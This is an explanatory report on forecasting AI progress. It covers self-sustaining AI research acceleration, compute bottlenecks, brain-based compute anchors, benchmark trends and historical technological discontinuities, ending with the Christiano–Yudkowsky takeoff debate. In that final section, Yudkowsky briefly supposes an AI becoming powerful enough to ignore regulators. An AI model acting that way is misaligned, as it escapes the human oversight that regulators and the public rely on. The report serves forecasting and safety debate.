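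Part of the gap between 12 and 2 may come from work that people would not have done without AI. For example, a researcher might finish a day's necessary work by noon with Claude's help, then spend the afternoon having it make charts that would have taken ten days by hand. She has done 11 days' work in one, measured by how long it would have taken without AI. But if the charts are barely useful, the project has advanced by little more than a day.

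In August 2025, Anthropic surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not otherwise have happened. This included optional tools and exploratory projects that were not worth doing by hand. People could already do these tasks, but AI reduced the effort enough to make them worthwhile. The survey is old for this field, and it does not show how much the extra work was worth.

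Measuring the benefit of AI systems by time saved can undervalue new work. If a researcher uses one to run an experiment with hundreds of variations that no team would have set up by hand, and the result changes the project's direction, recording the benefit as ten days saved would be misleading. A better measure would track which improvements in the final model depended on work previously judged too laborious, and how large those improvements were.

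Solutions to a few long-standing mathematical problems are evidence that AI can get past steps where people had failed. There is less evidence of this so far in AI research. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, quoted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), summarised METR as concluding that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to model training on its own. Most of the measured benefit therefore seems to come from speeding up human research, though companies would have good commercial reasons not to disclose a breakthrough made by AI.

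### Can faster research keep itself going?

AI that speeds up AI research leads to better AI, which speeds up the research further. Cunningham and colleagues call this acceleration *self-sustaining* if progress keeps speeding up without more staff, chips or other outside inputs. Even fully automated research might not achieve this, because the difficulty of finding improvements could grow faster than AI's ability to find them.

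They measure capability on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Their condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

return to research × research gained per ECI point × ECI points gained from better algorithms > 1

The return to research is how fast algorithms improve relative to how fast research effort grows. Cunningham and colleagues set it at 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each roughly tripled every year. They estimate the last term at 6.5, which means algorithms must become roughly 15% more efficient to raise the score by one point. The loop can therefore sustain itself if a model that scores one point higher makes research at least 15% more productive.

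To see whether AI meets this condition, they compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points higher. When Sonnet was released, there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers more productive. By the spring of 2026, Anthropic's staff were reporting a fourfold gain. That is about 9% per point, well short of the 15% threshold, which would have required about a tenfold gain over the 16 points. Cunningham and colleagues think the self-reported gain is too high, so the true figure is probably lower.

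The benefit per point may have risen recently, which this average would not show. If the first eight points had brought no benefit and the last eight had brought the whole fourfold gain, each of the last eight would be worth about 19%, above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the benefit per point is probably rising, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation is therefore better evidence about 2025 and early 2026 as a whole than about the latest models.

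The required gain is also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate that algorithms, including those used after pretraining, improve tenfold a year. If research effort still only tripled, the return to research would be 2.1 and the required gain would fall to about 7%, less than the estimated 9%. But research effort may now be growing faster too, which would lower the estimated return and raise the required gain again. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months.

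Even if the condition holds, the acceleration may be a temporary *growth spurt*. Suppose training consists of two equally costly processes and AI research improves only one of them. Making that process ten times cheaper cuts the total cost by 45%. Another tenfold improvement to the same process cuts the remaining cost by only 8%, because the other process now accounts for almost all of it. Progress then depends on whether AI can learn to improve the other process too.

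AI may also get much better at research without improving as quickly at other work. It can immediately measure whether an algorithm runs faster, but cannot so easily judge a business decision or a medical treatment. Cunningham and colleagues therefore think self-sustaining acceleration is more likely in tasks that are easy to check than across AI's abilities in general.

### Would AI researchers run out of experiments?

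AI researchers need compute to test their ideas. Cunningham and colleagues cite an estimate that final training runs used only 10% of OpenAI's research compute in 2024, and the rest went into experiments and other work that did not directly produce a released model. If AI supplied unlimited researchers but no additional chips, those researchers might spend most of their time waiting for results.

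*Slow corporations as an intuition pump for AI R&D automation* challenges this argument by imagining three companies with the same total compute, measured in H100 chips, but very different amounts of labour.

| | SlowCorp | NormalCorp | AutomatedCorp |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time available | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Researchers and engineers | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Median at a leading AI company | Similar to today's after rapid hiring | World's 100 best |
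| H100s | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Total compute in H100-years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

AutomatedCorp's 50 years represent one calendar year in which AI researchers work 50 times as fast as people. The essay's rough estimate is that NormalCorp could match what SlowCorp achieves in its week in a tenth of a year or less. The essay argues that if having less labour slows research at least tenfold, a similar increase should speed it up at least tenfold. Its best guess for AutomatedCorp is a speedup of about 20 times. Someone who expects SlowCorp to struggle but AutomatedCorp to gain little would have to explain why the amount of research labour today happens to be near the level where adding more stops helping.

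A commenter on the essay points out that SlowCorp would be badly adapted to its situation, because it would have 625,000 H100s per researcher but could not complete a normal training run in a week. If AI research had always had so much compute and so little labour, people would have developed faster training runs and more automatic searches. SlowCorp would then do much better, so the comparison would imply a smaller benefit from extra labour. The commenter admits that nobody knows how much better SlowCorp would do, which makes the tenfold guess hard to defend or refute.

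Another commenter argues that the relevant measure is the number of experiments a company can run at close to the size of its largest models. If each experiment needs 1% of the compute of a full training run, a company might have enough compute for 100 of them. If its total compute and the compute needed for a full training run both grow tenfold, it can still run only 100. On this view, the growth in compute since AlexNet does not show that experiments have become less of a constraint. Like Ho, the commenter doubts that researchers could have developed reasoning models on anything as small as GPT-2.

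One reply in the essay's defense is that AutomatedCorp could aim for smaller final models and run many more experiments near that size. Using 1,000 times less training compute would lose the equivalent of a little over four years of algorithmic progress, which much faster research might recover. This assumes that compute and better algorithms are interchangeable, which is not true for scale-dependent innovations because they would bring less benefit in smaller models.

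Adding workers also brings diminishing returns. A thousand research groups might repeat each other's discoveries rather than make a thousand times as many. Under one of the harsher penalties that economists use, having 50 times as many workers helps only about as much as making the original workers five times faster. AutomatedCorp's staff also think faster and are more skilled, so diminishing returns reduce the expected speed-up but don't eliminate it.

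Data from AI companies have not settled the dispute. In 2025 Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu estimated how easily labour could replace compute at four of them. Their basic model implied that the substitution was fairly easy, but a version based on experiments near the size of the largest models implied the opposite. Cunningham and colleagues call the findings inconclusive. They suggest giving teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and compute. A cheaper alternative is to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the compute, or both.

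METR's assessment of Anthropic offers some newer evidence. If AI caused most of the acceleration, extra research labour must still have been useful at the company's existing level of compute. Infobae reports that METR saw no major obstacle in algorithms, compute or data to further progress over the next 12 months. But METR changed its mind about this several times during the assessment and has little confidence in its conclusion. According to thezvi, Anthropic removed the published analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot tell how much compute for experiments contributed.

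Time can limit the feedback even when compute does not. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *How Suddenly will AI Accelerate the Pace of AI progress?*, estimate that training a new leading model takes about three months, although improvements after the main training can take much less. They also expect AI to take over different tasks at different times. Both make an instant change unlikely. They think the change could be fastest in software, because the work is entirely on computers and there is plenty of data to learn from. Better chip designs take longer to affect progress, since factories have to adopt the new technology and produce a stock of chips, and building new factories takes years.

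## Forecasts of human-level AI from compute thresholds

Several researchers have forecast when human-level AI will arrive by estimating how much compute it requires and when someone will be able to afford that much. Cryptographers predict when a cipher will be broken in a similar way, but they can calculate how much compute a proven method needs. The AI researchers had no such method, so most of them based their estimates of the required compute on the human brain.

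### A brain's worth of computing

In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1998) estimated the computing power needed to match the brain by scaling up from the retina. The retina detects edges and movement at about a million points, roughly ten times a second. Robot vision programs needed about 100 instructions for each detection, so a computer would need 100 × 1 million × 10 = 1 billion instructions a second to match the retina. The brain is about 100,000 times as large, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions a second for the whole brain.

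The best supercomputers of 1998 fell short of this by less than a factor of 100, but Moravec doubted that anyone would tie up a $20 million machine to imitate one person. He set the budget at $1,000. Since computing power per dollar was doubling every year, he expected machines at that price to be powerful enough in the 2020s.

Moravec's evidence that computing power set the pace of AI was that both had stalled over the same period. From 1960 to 1990, AI researchers used computers that ran about a million instructions a second, because falling prices let more people have a computer instead of letting each have a faster one. The economist Robin Hanson objected in *Peer Commentary on Moravec's Paper* (1998) that Moravec's successes, such as chess and speech recognition, came from fields that researchers already thought were limited by computing power. Many researchers had chosen other problems,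 where they thought the limit was how much their programs knew.

Moravec replied with a small model. If 1,000 researchers each have a computer that doubles in speed every year, they reach brain-scale computing in year 20. If the funder fires all but ten and spends the savings on their computers, those ten reach it in year 14. But Moravec thought ten people could not do enough trial and error by then. Hanson pointed out that the model did not include an estimate of how many trials the job would take. Without one, the hardware gives only an earliest date. Language models later acquired a great deal of knowledge by training on text, which favours Moravec's side of the argument, although they needed an enormous amount of text.

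In his 2001 essay *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, the inventor Ray Kurzweil multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations a second per connection. The result was 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations a second, 200 times Moravec's figure, yet Kurzweil expected a $1,000 computer to reach it by about 2023. He thought the doubling time would keep shrinking, and that simple neural-network calculations would cost at least 100 times less than ordinary ones.

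Moravec's hardware forecast was about right. Nvidia's RTX 4090, a graphics card that went on sale in 2022 for about $1,600, performs roughly 8 × 10¹³ operations a second. That is less than 1/200 of Kurzweil's target, though the gap is smaller for low-precision arithmetic. Kurzweil called such hardware "necessary but not sufficient" and allowed extra time for software. In Scientific American's *The Coming Merging of Mind and Machine* (2008), he expected people to have largely mastered the software by 2029.

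### From one date to a range of thresholds

Moravec and Kurzweil estimated the compute needed to run a human-level system. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra of Open Philanthropy, a research and grant-making organisation, instead estimated the compute needed to train one. She wanted to forecast when *transformative AI*, AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did, would arrive. Scott Alexander's review *Biological Anchors*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten, describes her method as estimating how much computing the brain does, working out how much training a neural network of that size would need, and adjusting for better algorithms.

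Cotra used six estimates of the training requirement, which she called anchors. The lowest is the computing a brain does while a person grows up, roughly 10²⁴ FLOP (10¹⁵ FLOP a second for a billion seconds, or about 30 years). The highest is all the computing that nervous systems did during evolution, with a median of about 10⁴¹ FLOP. Another anchor bases the size of the network on the amount of information in the human genome.

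The other three, to which Cotra gave the most weight, assume a neural network that does about as much computing as a brain. They differ in how much experience is needed to tell whether the network did well. If a second is enough, training takes relatively little compute. If a day is needed, training takes 86,400 times as much experience, which adds nearly five orders of magnitude to the compute.

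For each future year, Cotra reduced this range of requirements to account for expected algorithmic progress, then compared it with the amount of compute somebody might pay for. Her probability that transformative AI would be affordable that year was the probability that the requirement fell below that amount. She also left some probability that no amount of compute would be enough with the ideas of 2020. Her median date was around 2050.

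Cotra's lowest and highest anchors differ by 17 orders of magnitude, and compute would take 28 years to grow that much even if it increased fourfold a year. If Moravec's estimate of the brain's computing power were too low by a factor of 100, his forecast would be delayed by only seven years at his assumed growth rate. In Cotra's method, the choice of anchor matters much more than the estimate of the brain's computing power.

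In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, his February 2026 follow-up on Astral Codex Ten, Alexander judged that Cotra's premises had been impressively accurate but that her date was about twenty years too late. His verdict on the date is itself a forecast, because transformative AI has not arrived. But one of her assumptions does look too cautious. For the evolution anchor, she assumed that better algorithms would halve the compute requirement every two years, a 32-fold reduction in a decade. At the threefold yearly improvement that Anson Ho's essay gives as a central estimate, the reduction would be 59,000-fold. The difference is equivalent to more than five years of fourfold annual growth in compute. However, Ho's figure is very uncertain and describes how efficiently models learn to predict text, which may not be the relevant skill.

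### Why should a machine need what a brain needs?

Eliezer Yudkowsky rejected this approach in 2021. He argued that an AI system will work differently from a brain, so we can't infer how much computing the AI will need from how much a brain does. The brain also runs on about 20 watts, but nobody would expect human-level AI to arrive when engineers learned to supply a computer with that much power. He complained that such estimates tend to put human-level AI about 30 years away, whenever people make them.

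Kurzweil's 2029, which he first gave in 1999, and Cotra's 2050 both fit that pattern, but Moravec's dates fit it less well. In *Robot Predictions Evolution* (2004), Moravec recalls that in the early 1970s he thought a project on the scale of Apollo could provide the computing power in ten years. By the mid-1980s he expected an affordable machine to provide it by about 2020 or 2030.

Holden Karnofsky of Open Philanthropy replied to Yudkowsky that Cotra's method was useful for roughly bounding the date, not for pinpointing it. Erdil (2025), in *What AI can currently do is not the story*, gives a good reason to expect at least an upper bound. Since the brain exists, a neural network could perform any cognitive task a person can, given 10¹⁵ FLOP a second to run on, 10²⁴ FLOP of training, as much data as a person sees in a lifetime, and a learning algorithm as good as the brain's. The first three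 are now available for most tasks. Training runs passed 10²⁴ FLOP around 2023, and human-level AI did not follow, so Erdil infers that the algorithms are still inferior to the brain's in many areas.

The remaining threshold is therefore the compute needed to find better algorithms. Erdil assumes that people have already used between 10²⁶ and 10³⁰ FLOP on AI, and that evolution could not have used more than 10⁴⁵. If the amount needed is equally likely to lie anywhere between what people have used and evolution's maximum on a logarithmic scale, a further thousandfold increase by 2030 covers three of at least 15 orders of magnitude. That gives about a 20% chance of success, which he halves to allow for errors in the model. He thinks the true chance is higher than 10%, because developers can make up for a worse algorithm with more training compute.

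Yudkowsky's objection therefore succeeds against any attempt to derive a date directly from the brain's computing power, but not against the weaker claim that the brain gives an upper limit on how much is needed. That limit is so high that it rules out very little. Most of Erdil's 10% comes from spreading his uncertainty evenly over a huge range, and he has no evidence that the answer is equally likely to lie anywhere in it.

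### One major ability per thousandfold increase

In April 2025, Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu, who had both worked at Epoch AI, explained a different kind of compute forecast to the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in *AGI is still 30 years away*. They said that over roughly the past decade, training compute had grown by nine or ten orders of magnitude and AI had gained about three major abilities: playing complex games, using language, and abstract reasoning, including maths and programming. That is about one ability every three years, or every three orders of magnitude of compute.

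Besiroglu suggested that AI might still lack coherence over long periods, the ability to act independently, and a full understanding of images, sound and text together. He estimated that developers could afford only three or four more orders of magnitude of compute before data centres, power plants and chip factories took up a sizeable share of world output. That would be enough for about one more ability. Erdil forecast that AI would be able to do literally everything a remote worker can do by around 2045, and Besiroglu's forecast was about five years earlier.

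The conclusion depends heavily on how many abilities are missing and on which version of the rule one uses.

| Abilities still missing in 2025 | Date, at one every three years | Extra compute, at one per three orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2028 | 1,000× |
| 2 | 2031 | 1 million× |
| 3 | 2034 | 1 billion× |
| 5 | 2040 | 10¹⁵× |

There is no standard way to count abilities, and people can only guess how many are still missing. In his essay a month earlier, Erdil listed question answering, reading comprehension, image generation, programming and mathematics as important abilities that a 2016 overview of AI had not mentioned. By that count, new abilities arrived faster than one every three years. The missing abilities might also split into smaller ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, another forecaster, thinks the most plausible gaps are learning continuously on the job and learning from little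 data, neither of which is on Besiroglu's list.

The past decade also cannot show whether compute or calendar time determines the rate of progress, because both increased together. The two versions of the rule differ slightly even for that period, because compute grew by nine or ten orders of magnitude between AlexNet in 2012 and the models of early 2025, or about three orders every four years rather than every three. They differ much more if compute growth slows. With three abilities missing, the calendar rule gives 2034, but the compute rule gives no date unless someone finds a way to afford a billionfold increase in compute.

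Patel's best counterexample was reasoning, which developers had added to existing language models with, by his rough estimate, 1% more compute. Besiroglu replied that this looks easy only in hindsight, because a team that wanted a reasoning model in 2015 would have needed tens of thousands of chips, trillions of words of text and a way to run the model fast enough to learn from its own attempts. He expects the ability to act independently to look just as simple once someone has achieved it.

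His reply explains why reasoning came late, but it weakens the forecast. If one base model trained with a huge amount of compute can support several additions that each need little more, the next ability need not require another thousandfold increase. Compute would still set a threshold for the base, and developers may already have crossed it. Erdil answered that AlphaZero, DeepMind's successor to AlphaGo, had also looked like a foundation for general intelligence, until people tried to extend it to mathematics and got poor results. Nobody could tell in 2025 whether language models would turn out the same way.

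### What the systems of 2026 show

Erdil and Besiroglu made predictions and said what would change their minds, so part of their view can be tested. Erdil thought AI would probably be able to book a flight by the end of 2025. OpenAI launched an agent in July 2025 and advertised it for planning and booking travel, though the advertising doesn't establish how reliably it worked. Erdil considered booking a flight a weak test because even travel agents spend little of their time on it.

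Besiroglu gave OpenAI a 40% chance of reaching $100 billion in revenue, but said that only something like $500 billion would change his view very much. Axios, citing unnamed sources, reported that OpenAI's annual recurring revenue was nearing $70 billion (*OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B*, September 2026). If that figure is right, OpenAI is close to $100 billion but still far from $500 billion.

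Besiroglu's most informative test was for an AI to finish a newly released computer game that it had never read about. The closest test to this is ARC-AGI-3, a set of small interactive puzzles whose rules the player has to discover by acting. People can solve all of them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reports that Astra scored 62.7% under standard conditions and 99.9% with memory-management features designed by OpenAI. The best score in March had been 0.5%. This is much faster progress in acting independently than a forecast of 2045 would suggest, but the puzzles are far shorter and simpler than most commercial games.

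Astra's answer to Erdős's problem on sums of subsets makes it hard to defend another of Erdil's complaints, that no reasoning model had ever produced an even slightly interesting mathematical idea.

None of this tests the rule of three orders of magnitude, because the companies have not published the training compute of their closed 2026 models. Astra's gains fit the rule if it used a thousand times more compute than the models of early 2025, but if it used ten times more, the rule is badly wrong. Ho's remark that training compute had hardly grown in the year before February 2026 suggests the smaller figure, but the remark predates Astra.

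### Many thresholds instead of one

Moravec imagined human abilities as a landscape that a flood slowly covers. Arithmetic lay in the lowlands and was already under water, chess and theorem-proving stood in the foothills, and hand-eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks. The water level is the available computing power, and the height of each ability is its threshold.

In 2023, Tom Davidson built an economic model on a similar idea. He divided AI research and chip development into many tasks and assumed that AI takes them over one after another as *effective compute* grows. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. The important quantities are the effective compute AI needs to do all the tasks, which Davidson took from the same brain-based reasoning as Cotra, and the gap between that amount and what it needs to do 20% of them.

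For example, suppose the gap is four orders of magnitude, compute grows fourfold a year and algorithms improve threefold. Effective compute then grows twelvefold a year, and AI goes from 20% of the tasks to all of them in 3.7 years. The transition would be faster if each newly automated task also speeds up research, as it does in Davidson's model.

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) extends this to the whole economy. Investment buys effective compute, which AI uses to learn new tasks and to do more work on those it has already learned. The extra output then pays for further investment. *GATE* acknowledges that it leaves out the supply and quality of data and treats the list of tasks as fixed. It also gives algorithmic progress a single value at every scale, an assumption that Gundlach and colleagues found to be wrong for the most important innovations.

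These models don't require an estimate of how many big abilities are missing, but they do require a guess about how thresholds are spread. If the thresholds for nine-tenths of the tasks lie within two orders of magnitude of current compute and the rest lie ten orders further on, research could speed up greatly and then stall. Neither the brain nor the record of tasks already automated shows how far away the last thresholds are.

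### Extending a measured trend

*AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that benchmarks now give better evidence than comparisons with the brain. It extrapolates METR's time horizons to the arrival of an *automated coder*, an AI that could replace a company's whole coding staff. Forecasters still have to guess which time horizon corresponds to that ability. The model then adjusts the trend for slower growth in compute and staff, for AI's help with research, and for the possibility that each doubling of the horizon is easier than the last.

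Eli Lifland, one of the team, gets a median date of late 2030 for the automated coder from his own settings. He moves this to mid-2032 to allow for mistakes in the model and possible shortages of data. He gives a 10% chance that it arrives by 2027 and a 10% chance that it arrives after 2085.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* focuses on one of these adjustments. Parker Whitfill, Ben Snodin and Joel Becker tie growth in the time horizon to growth in compute because they assume that experiments, and therefore compute, drive algorithmic progress. On this assumption, a horizon that had been doubling every seven months would double every 14 months if compute growth halved.

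They applied this to OpenAI's spending projections, in which compute grows at nearly its old rate until about 2028 and then slows. AI would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2033, instead of 2029 on the simple trend. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the progress towards them has to happen after the slowdown.

As a check, the team compared models of different sizes within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, where the algorithms were the same. Larger models had longer horizons, and a single slope explained 91% of the variation, although the gains levelled off somewhat for the largest models. This supports the claim that more training compute lengthens the horizon. It does not test the assumption that algorithms improve only as fast as compute allows. That assumption also rules out a self-sustaining acceleration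 from AI researchers.

More recent data cast doubt on the 2033 date. A working month is about 167 hours, less than four doublings from METR's estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. Even at seven months per doubling, models would reach that length in 2028, before most of the projected slowdown, and at the faster rate of 2024 and 2025 they would reach it in 2027. The 12-hour estimate is very uncertain. The forecast for 80% success is probably more useful now, since models are much further from that milestone.

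### Which forecasts moved, and why

The dates below refer to different achievements, so the rows are not directly comparable with one another.

| Forecaster | What the date refers to | Earlier date | Later date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec | Affordable hardware equal to a brain | 2020 to 2030 (made in the mid-1980s) | About 2030 (made in the 1990s) |
| Kurzweil | Human-level AI | 2029 (made in 1999) | 2029 (made in 2008) |
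| Cotra | Transformative AI | About 2050 (made in 2020) | About 2040 (made in 2022) |
| Davidson | AI that matches people at all cognitive tasks | 2040 | Late 2020s or early 2030s, with newer data |
| AI Futures | AI that outperforms the best human programmers | 2027 to 2028 (made in April 2025) | 2032 (made in December 2025) |

Moravec's date barely moved, although he raised his estimate of the brain's computing power tenfold and assumed a $1,000 computer instead of a $10,000 one. Computing costs had fallen faster than he expected, which roughly offset both changes. Cotra brought her date forward partly because she had lowered her bar for transformative AI. The date from Davidson's model moved because compute and algorithms both improved faster than he had assumed.

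The AI Futures team moved in the opposite direction. Its revised equations reflect an expectation that AI will speed up research less before coding is fully automated, and the team says this change affected its forecast more than any new evidence did. METR's later estimate that the pace of Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled is directly relevant to that assumption. The trend in METR's horizon is also relevant. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) puts its doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months, down from the original seven.

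## How often technologies have jumped, and how well the timing was foreseen

Most forecasts of human-level AI extend a trend, so they assume that the trend will not suddenly jump. In its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015–2020), the research group AI Impacts checked how often past technologies had jumped.

### Measuring a jump in years

AI Impacts sized each jump, or discontinuity, by how early it arrived compared with the earlier trend:

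size = (progress since the last record ÷ earlier progress per year) − years since the last record

Suppose a record stands at 600 units and has been rising by 2 a year, and five years later a new machine reaches 800. At the old rate, that gain would have taken 100 years, so the discontinuity is 95 years. A discontinuity is *large* if it is at least 100 years, and *robust* if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with an established trend.

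This method misses one kind of step change. If a field stands still for a century and then makes a century's expected progress at once, the formula gives zero. That could happen wherever one difficult step holds up all the others.

Jumps also look small in fields that already move fast. A tenfold improvement equals about a century of progress on a measure that grows 2.3% a year, but less than two years on one that grows fourfold a year. At fourfold growth, a large discontinuity would have to be a factor of 10⁶⁰, so no advance in AI could qualify on this scale. For example, AlexNet, the image-recognition network of 2012, cut the best error rate in its contest by 11 percentage points, compared with 2 points the year before. Measured against a trend based on two data points, that is five and a half years of progress in one year, a discontinuity of only four and a half years.

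### Ten clear jumps

In *Discontinuous progress in history*, Grace (2020) reports that ten events produced large, robust discontinuities in the 37 trends the group examined. (The project's main page counts 38.)

| Date | Event | Measure that jumped | Years of earlier progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2650 BC | Pyramid of Djoser | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 |
| 1858 | First transatlantic telegraph cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 2,085 |
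| 1858 | SS *Great Eastern*, a steamship | Ship size | About 400 |
| 1866 | Second working transatlantic cable | Speed of a short message across the Atlantic | 1,335 |
| 1918 | Paris Gun, a German long-range gun | Height reached by a man-made object | 227 |
| 1919 | First non-stop transatlantic flight | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | 351 |
| 1931 | George Washington Bridge | Longest bridge span | Over 100 |
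| 1945 | Nuclear weapons | Explosive power per unit of weight | About 7,000 |
| 1957 | Intercontinental ballistic missile | Speed of a military load across the Atlantic | About 500 |
| 1987 | A ceramic superconductor | Highest temperature of superconduction | 140 |

AI Impacts also reports a much larger count of 63 events and 88 discontinuities of at least ten years, but only 20 of the 88 were robust. The rest include two obscure 18th-century cotton gins that seem over a thousand years ahead of their time, probably because few records of earlier machines survive. The ten events are therefore better evidence than this larger count.

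Even some of the ten depend on the choice of curve. The *Great Eastern* was about 400 years early if ship sizes grew exponentially. But the Royal Navy's largest ships had been growing faster than that, along a curve that would have reached infinite size in the late 1860s. Grace finds that the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early by that curve.

### Nuclear explosives and penicillin

An explosive's relative effectiveness is the number of kilograms of TNT needed to match one kilogram of it. According to Grace, the relative effectiveness of chemical explosives rose from about 0.5 to 2 over roughly a thousand years. The first nuclear weapons reached about 4,500.

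If effectiveness had kept rising by the same amount each year, that increase would have taken three million years. If it had kept doubling twice every thousand years, the 11 doublings would have taken about 5,600 years. AI Impacts, using its own data on individual explosives, estimates the jump at about 7,000 years.

Grace suggests several reasons for the jump. Fission was a newly discovered energy source, far more concentrated than chemical energy. A chain reaction needs a minimum mass of material, so a bomb with too little does not produce a smaller nuclear explosion. The Manhattan Project also cost about $23 billion in 2018 dollars, presumably far more than earlier research on explosives. And by the time physicists understood that a bomb was possible, building one was already worth a huge effort. But the researchers found no clear jump in explosive power per dollar, although their cost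 estimates are very uncertain.

Penicillin, by contrast, caused no discontinuity of even ten years in US deaths from syphilis. Deaths fell steeply around the time it arrived, but the fastest fall came slightly before doctors could have used it widely. Doctors already had an effective drug, nicknamed the "magic bullet", and penicillin does not seem to have worked much better among patients who took the drugs. Its main advantage was being far less unpleasant, which made people more likely to accept treatment. A measure that included patients' suffering might show a bigger change, but Grace and her colleagues could not find the data for one. Their rough impression was that treatment had already been improving very quickly.

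### Why one in three is too high

Of the 38 trends, 12 (32%) had at least one large, robust discontinuity. AI Impacts (2019) had looked for such trends, collecting around 90 suggestions from friends, questions on Facebook and Quora, people who responded to a bounty, and a Google Images search for abrupt graphs. It left about 50 of them unexamined or unfinished.

This selection could have greatly inflated the share of trends found to have jumped. If people were twice as likely to suggest a trend that had jumped as one that had not, the true share would be about 19%, and if they were ten times as likely, it would be about 4%. AI Impacts therefore calls its results a loose upper bound for similar trends. The true share could still exceed that bound, because the researchers examined some trends over short periods and could have missed jumps outside them.

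The forecaster Nuño Sempere tried to avoid a sample chosen for its jumps by starting with 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list, whose editors had probably not picked them for that reason. He judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one, and 18 probably had none. He called 12 of the discontinuities big and guessed that a third of those would count as large and robust under the stricter method. That gives 4 in 50, which he rounds to about 10%. For a technology that does jump at some point, he puts the chance of the jump happening in a given year at about 1%.

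Sempere mostly relied on Wikipedia articles and his own judgment, and he suspects that his interest in discontinuities led him to see too many. His guess of a third has some support, however. The other team had investigated eight of his technologies and found discontinuities in three, all large and robust.

The surveys also count different things. Sempere found big discontinuities in 24% of both broad and narrow technologies, although one might expect more in a broad technology such as aviation, which contains many trends that could each jump. His survey is probably the better guide to how common jumps are, and the measured trends are better evidence of how large they can be.

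### Do the measures people care about move smoothly?

AI Impacts found an average of 4.6 discontinuities per trend in product features that were not the main point of the product, such as the size of a ship, but only 0.3 in measures of how well a product did its job, such as cotton cleaned per person per day. None of the discontinuities in the second group were large. That group had only six trends, and both averages include the doubtful jumps.

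The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano would expect this pattern. In an online exchange, Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) argued about whether AI will change the world gradually or all at once. Christiano thinks that progress is smooth where many people are spending heavily to improve the same thing, because they have already taken the easy gains, and that large jumps come from neglected areas. He attributes AlphaGo's lead to a large laboratory entering a field where one programmer could set the record, and counts even that as a jump of only a few years. He expects companies to invest trillions of dollars in AI before it becomes overwhelmingly powerful, so it would no longer be a neglected area.

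Christiano therefore predicts that the world economy will double within four years before it first doubles within one. He also expects AI to make AI research twice as fast at some stage, then to double the pace again in perhaps six months, and again in three more. He argues that if one system could improve itself enormously in a day, an earlier system could have made the same improvement in a month and would have finished first.

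Yudkowsky replies that some part of an invention's history is always continuous, but not necessarily the part that matters. The Wright brothers built prototypes before their Flyer, but those prototypes did not fly 80% slower than the Flyer. No earlier currency had 95% of Bitcoin's ideas and a tenth of its transactions. His main example is human evolution. Chimpanzees share most of the human brain design but have had far less than a tenth of humans' impact.

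He also compares self-improving AI to a nuclear chain reaction, where the multiplication factor k is the average number of further fissions that each fission causes. One fission leads to kⁿ fissions after n generations, so a smooth change of 0.2% in k can make the result jump. After 10,000 generations, the reaction has shrunk to 0.00005 of its starting size if k is 0.999, but has grown 22,000-fold if k is 1.001.

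Yudkowsky does not expect economic output to give much warning. He points out that researchers can already design a vaccine in a day and that most of the remaining delay comes from regulation, so an AI that designed one in an hour would hardly affect the economy. In his view, growth could stay near its usual rate until an AI became powerful enough to ignore regulators.

The history of past technologies gives some support to both sides. The low rate of jumps in product performance favours Christiano. But explosive power per dollar, which is closer to an overall measure of value than power per kilogram, shows no clear jump in 1945. Someone who watched only that measure would have missed the arrival of nuclear weapons, one of the most important changes in the history of war.

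### What would tell the two views apart?

Christiano and Yudkowsky had trouble finding anything to bet on. Christiano guessed that OpenAI's early coding model, Codex, would soon be worth less than $10 million a year and then double in value annually, reaching at most about $320 million after five years. Yudkowsky said he would have no right to be very surprised if Codex stagnated for five years or took a massive leap in two. AI coding tools now earn far more than Christiano's figure, but their income may still have grown smoothly, only faster than he guessed.

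Christiano and Yudkowsky did record one disagreement with a date. In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*, Christiano (2022) put the chance that an AI would be able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 at under 8%, while Yudkowsky put it above 16%. OpenAI reported a gold-medal performance in July 2025. If that meets the terms, it is one bit of evidence in Yudkowsky's favour, because he had given the outcome twice the probability. The absence of a gold medal would have been only about an eighth of a bit in Christiano's favour, because the two had given that outcome similar probabilities, 92% and 84%.

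This result is stronger evidence about the speed of progress than about its smoothness. Google DeepMind's systems had reached silver-medal standard the year before, so the step to gold was not especially large. Yudkowsky also thought gold was unlikely, and one bit is not much evidence for settling a disagreement about how the world will change.

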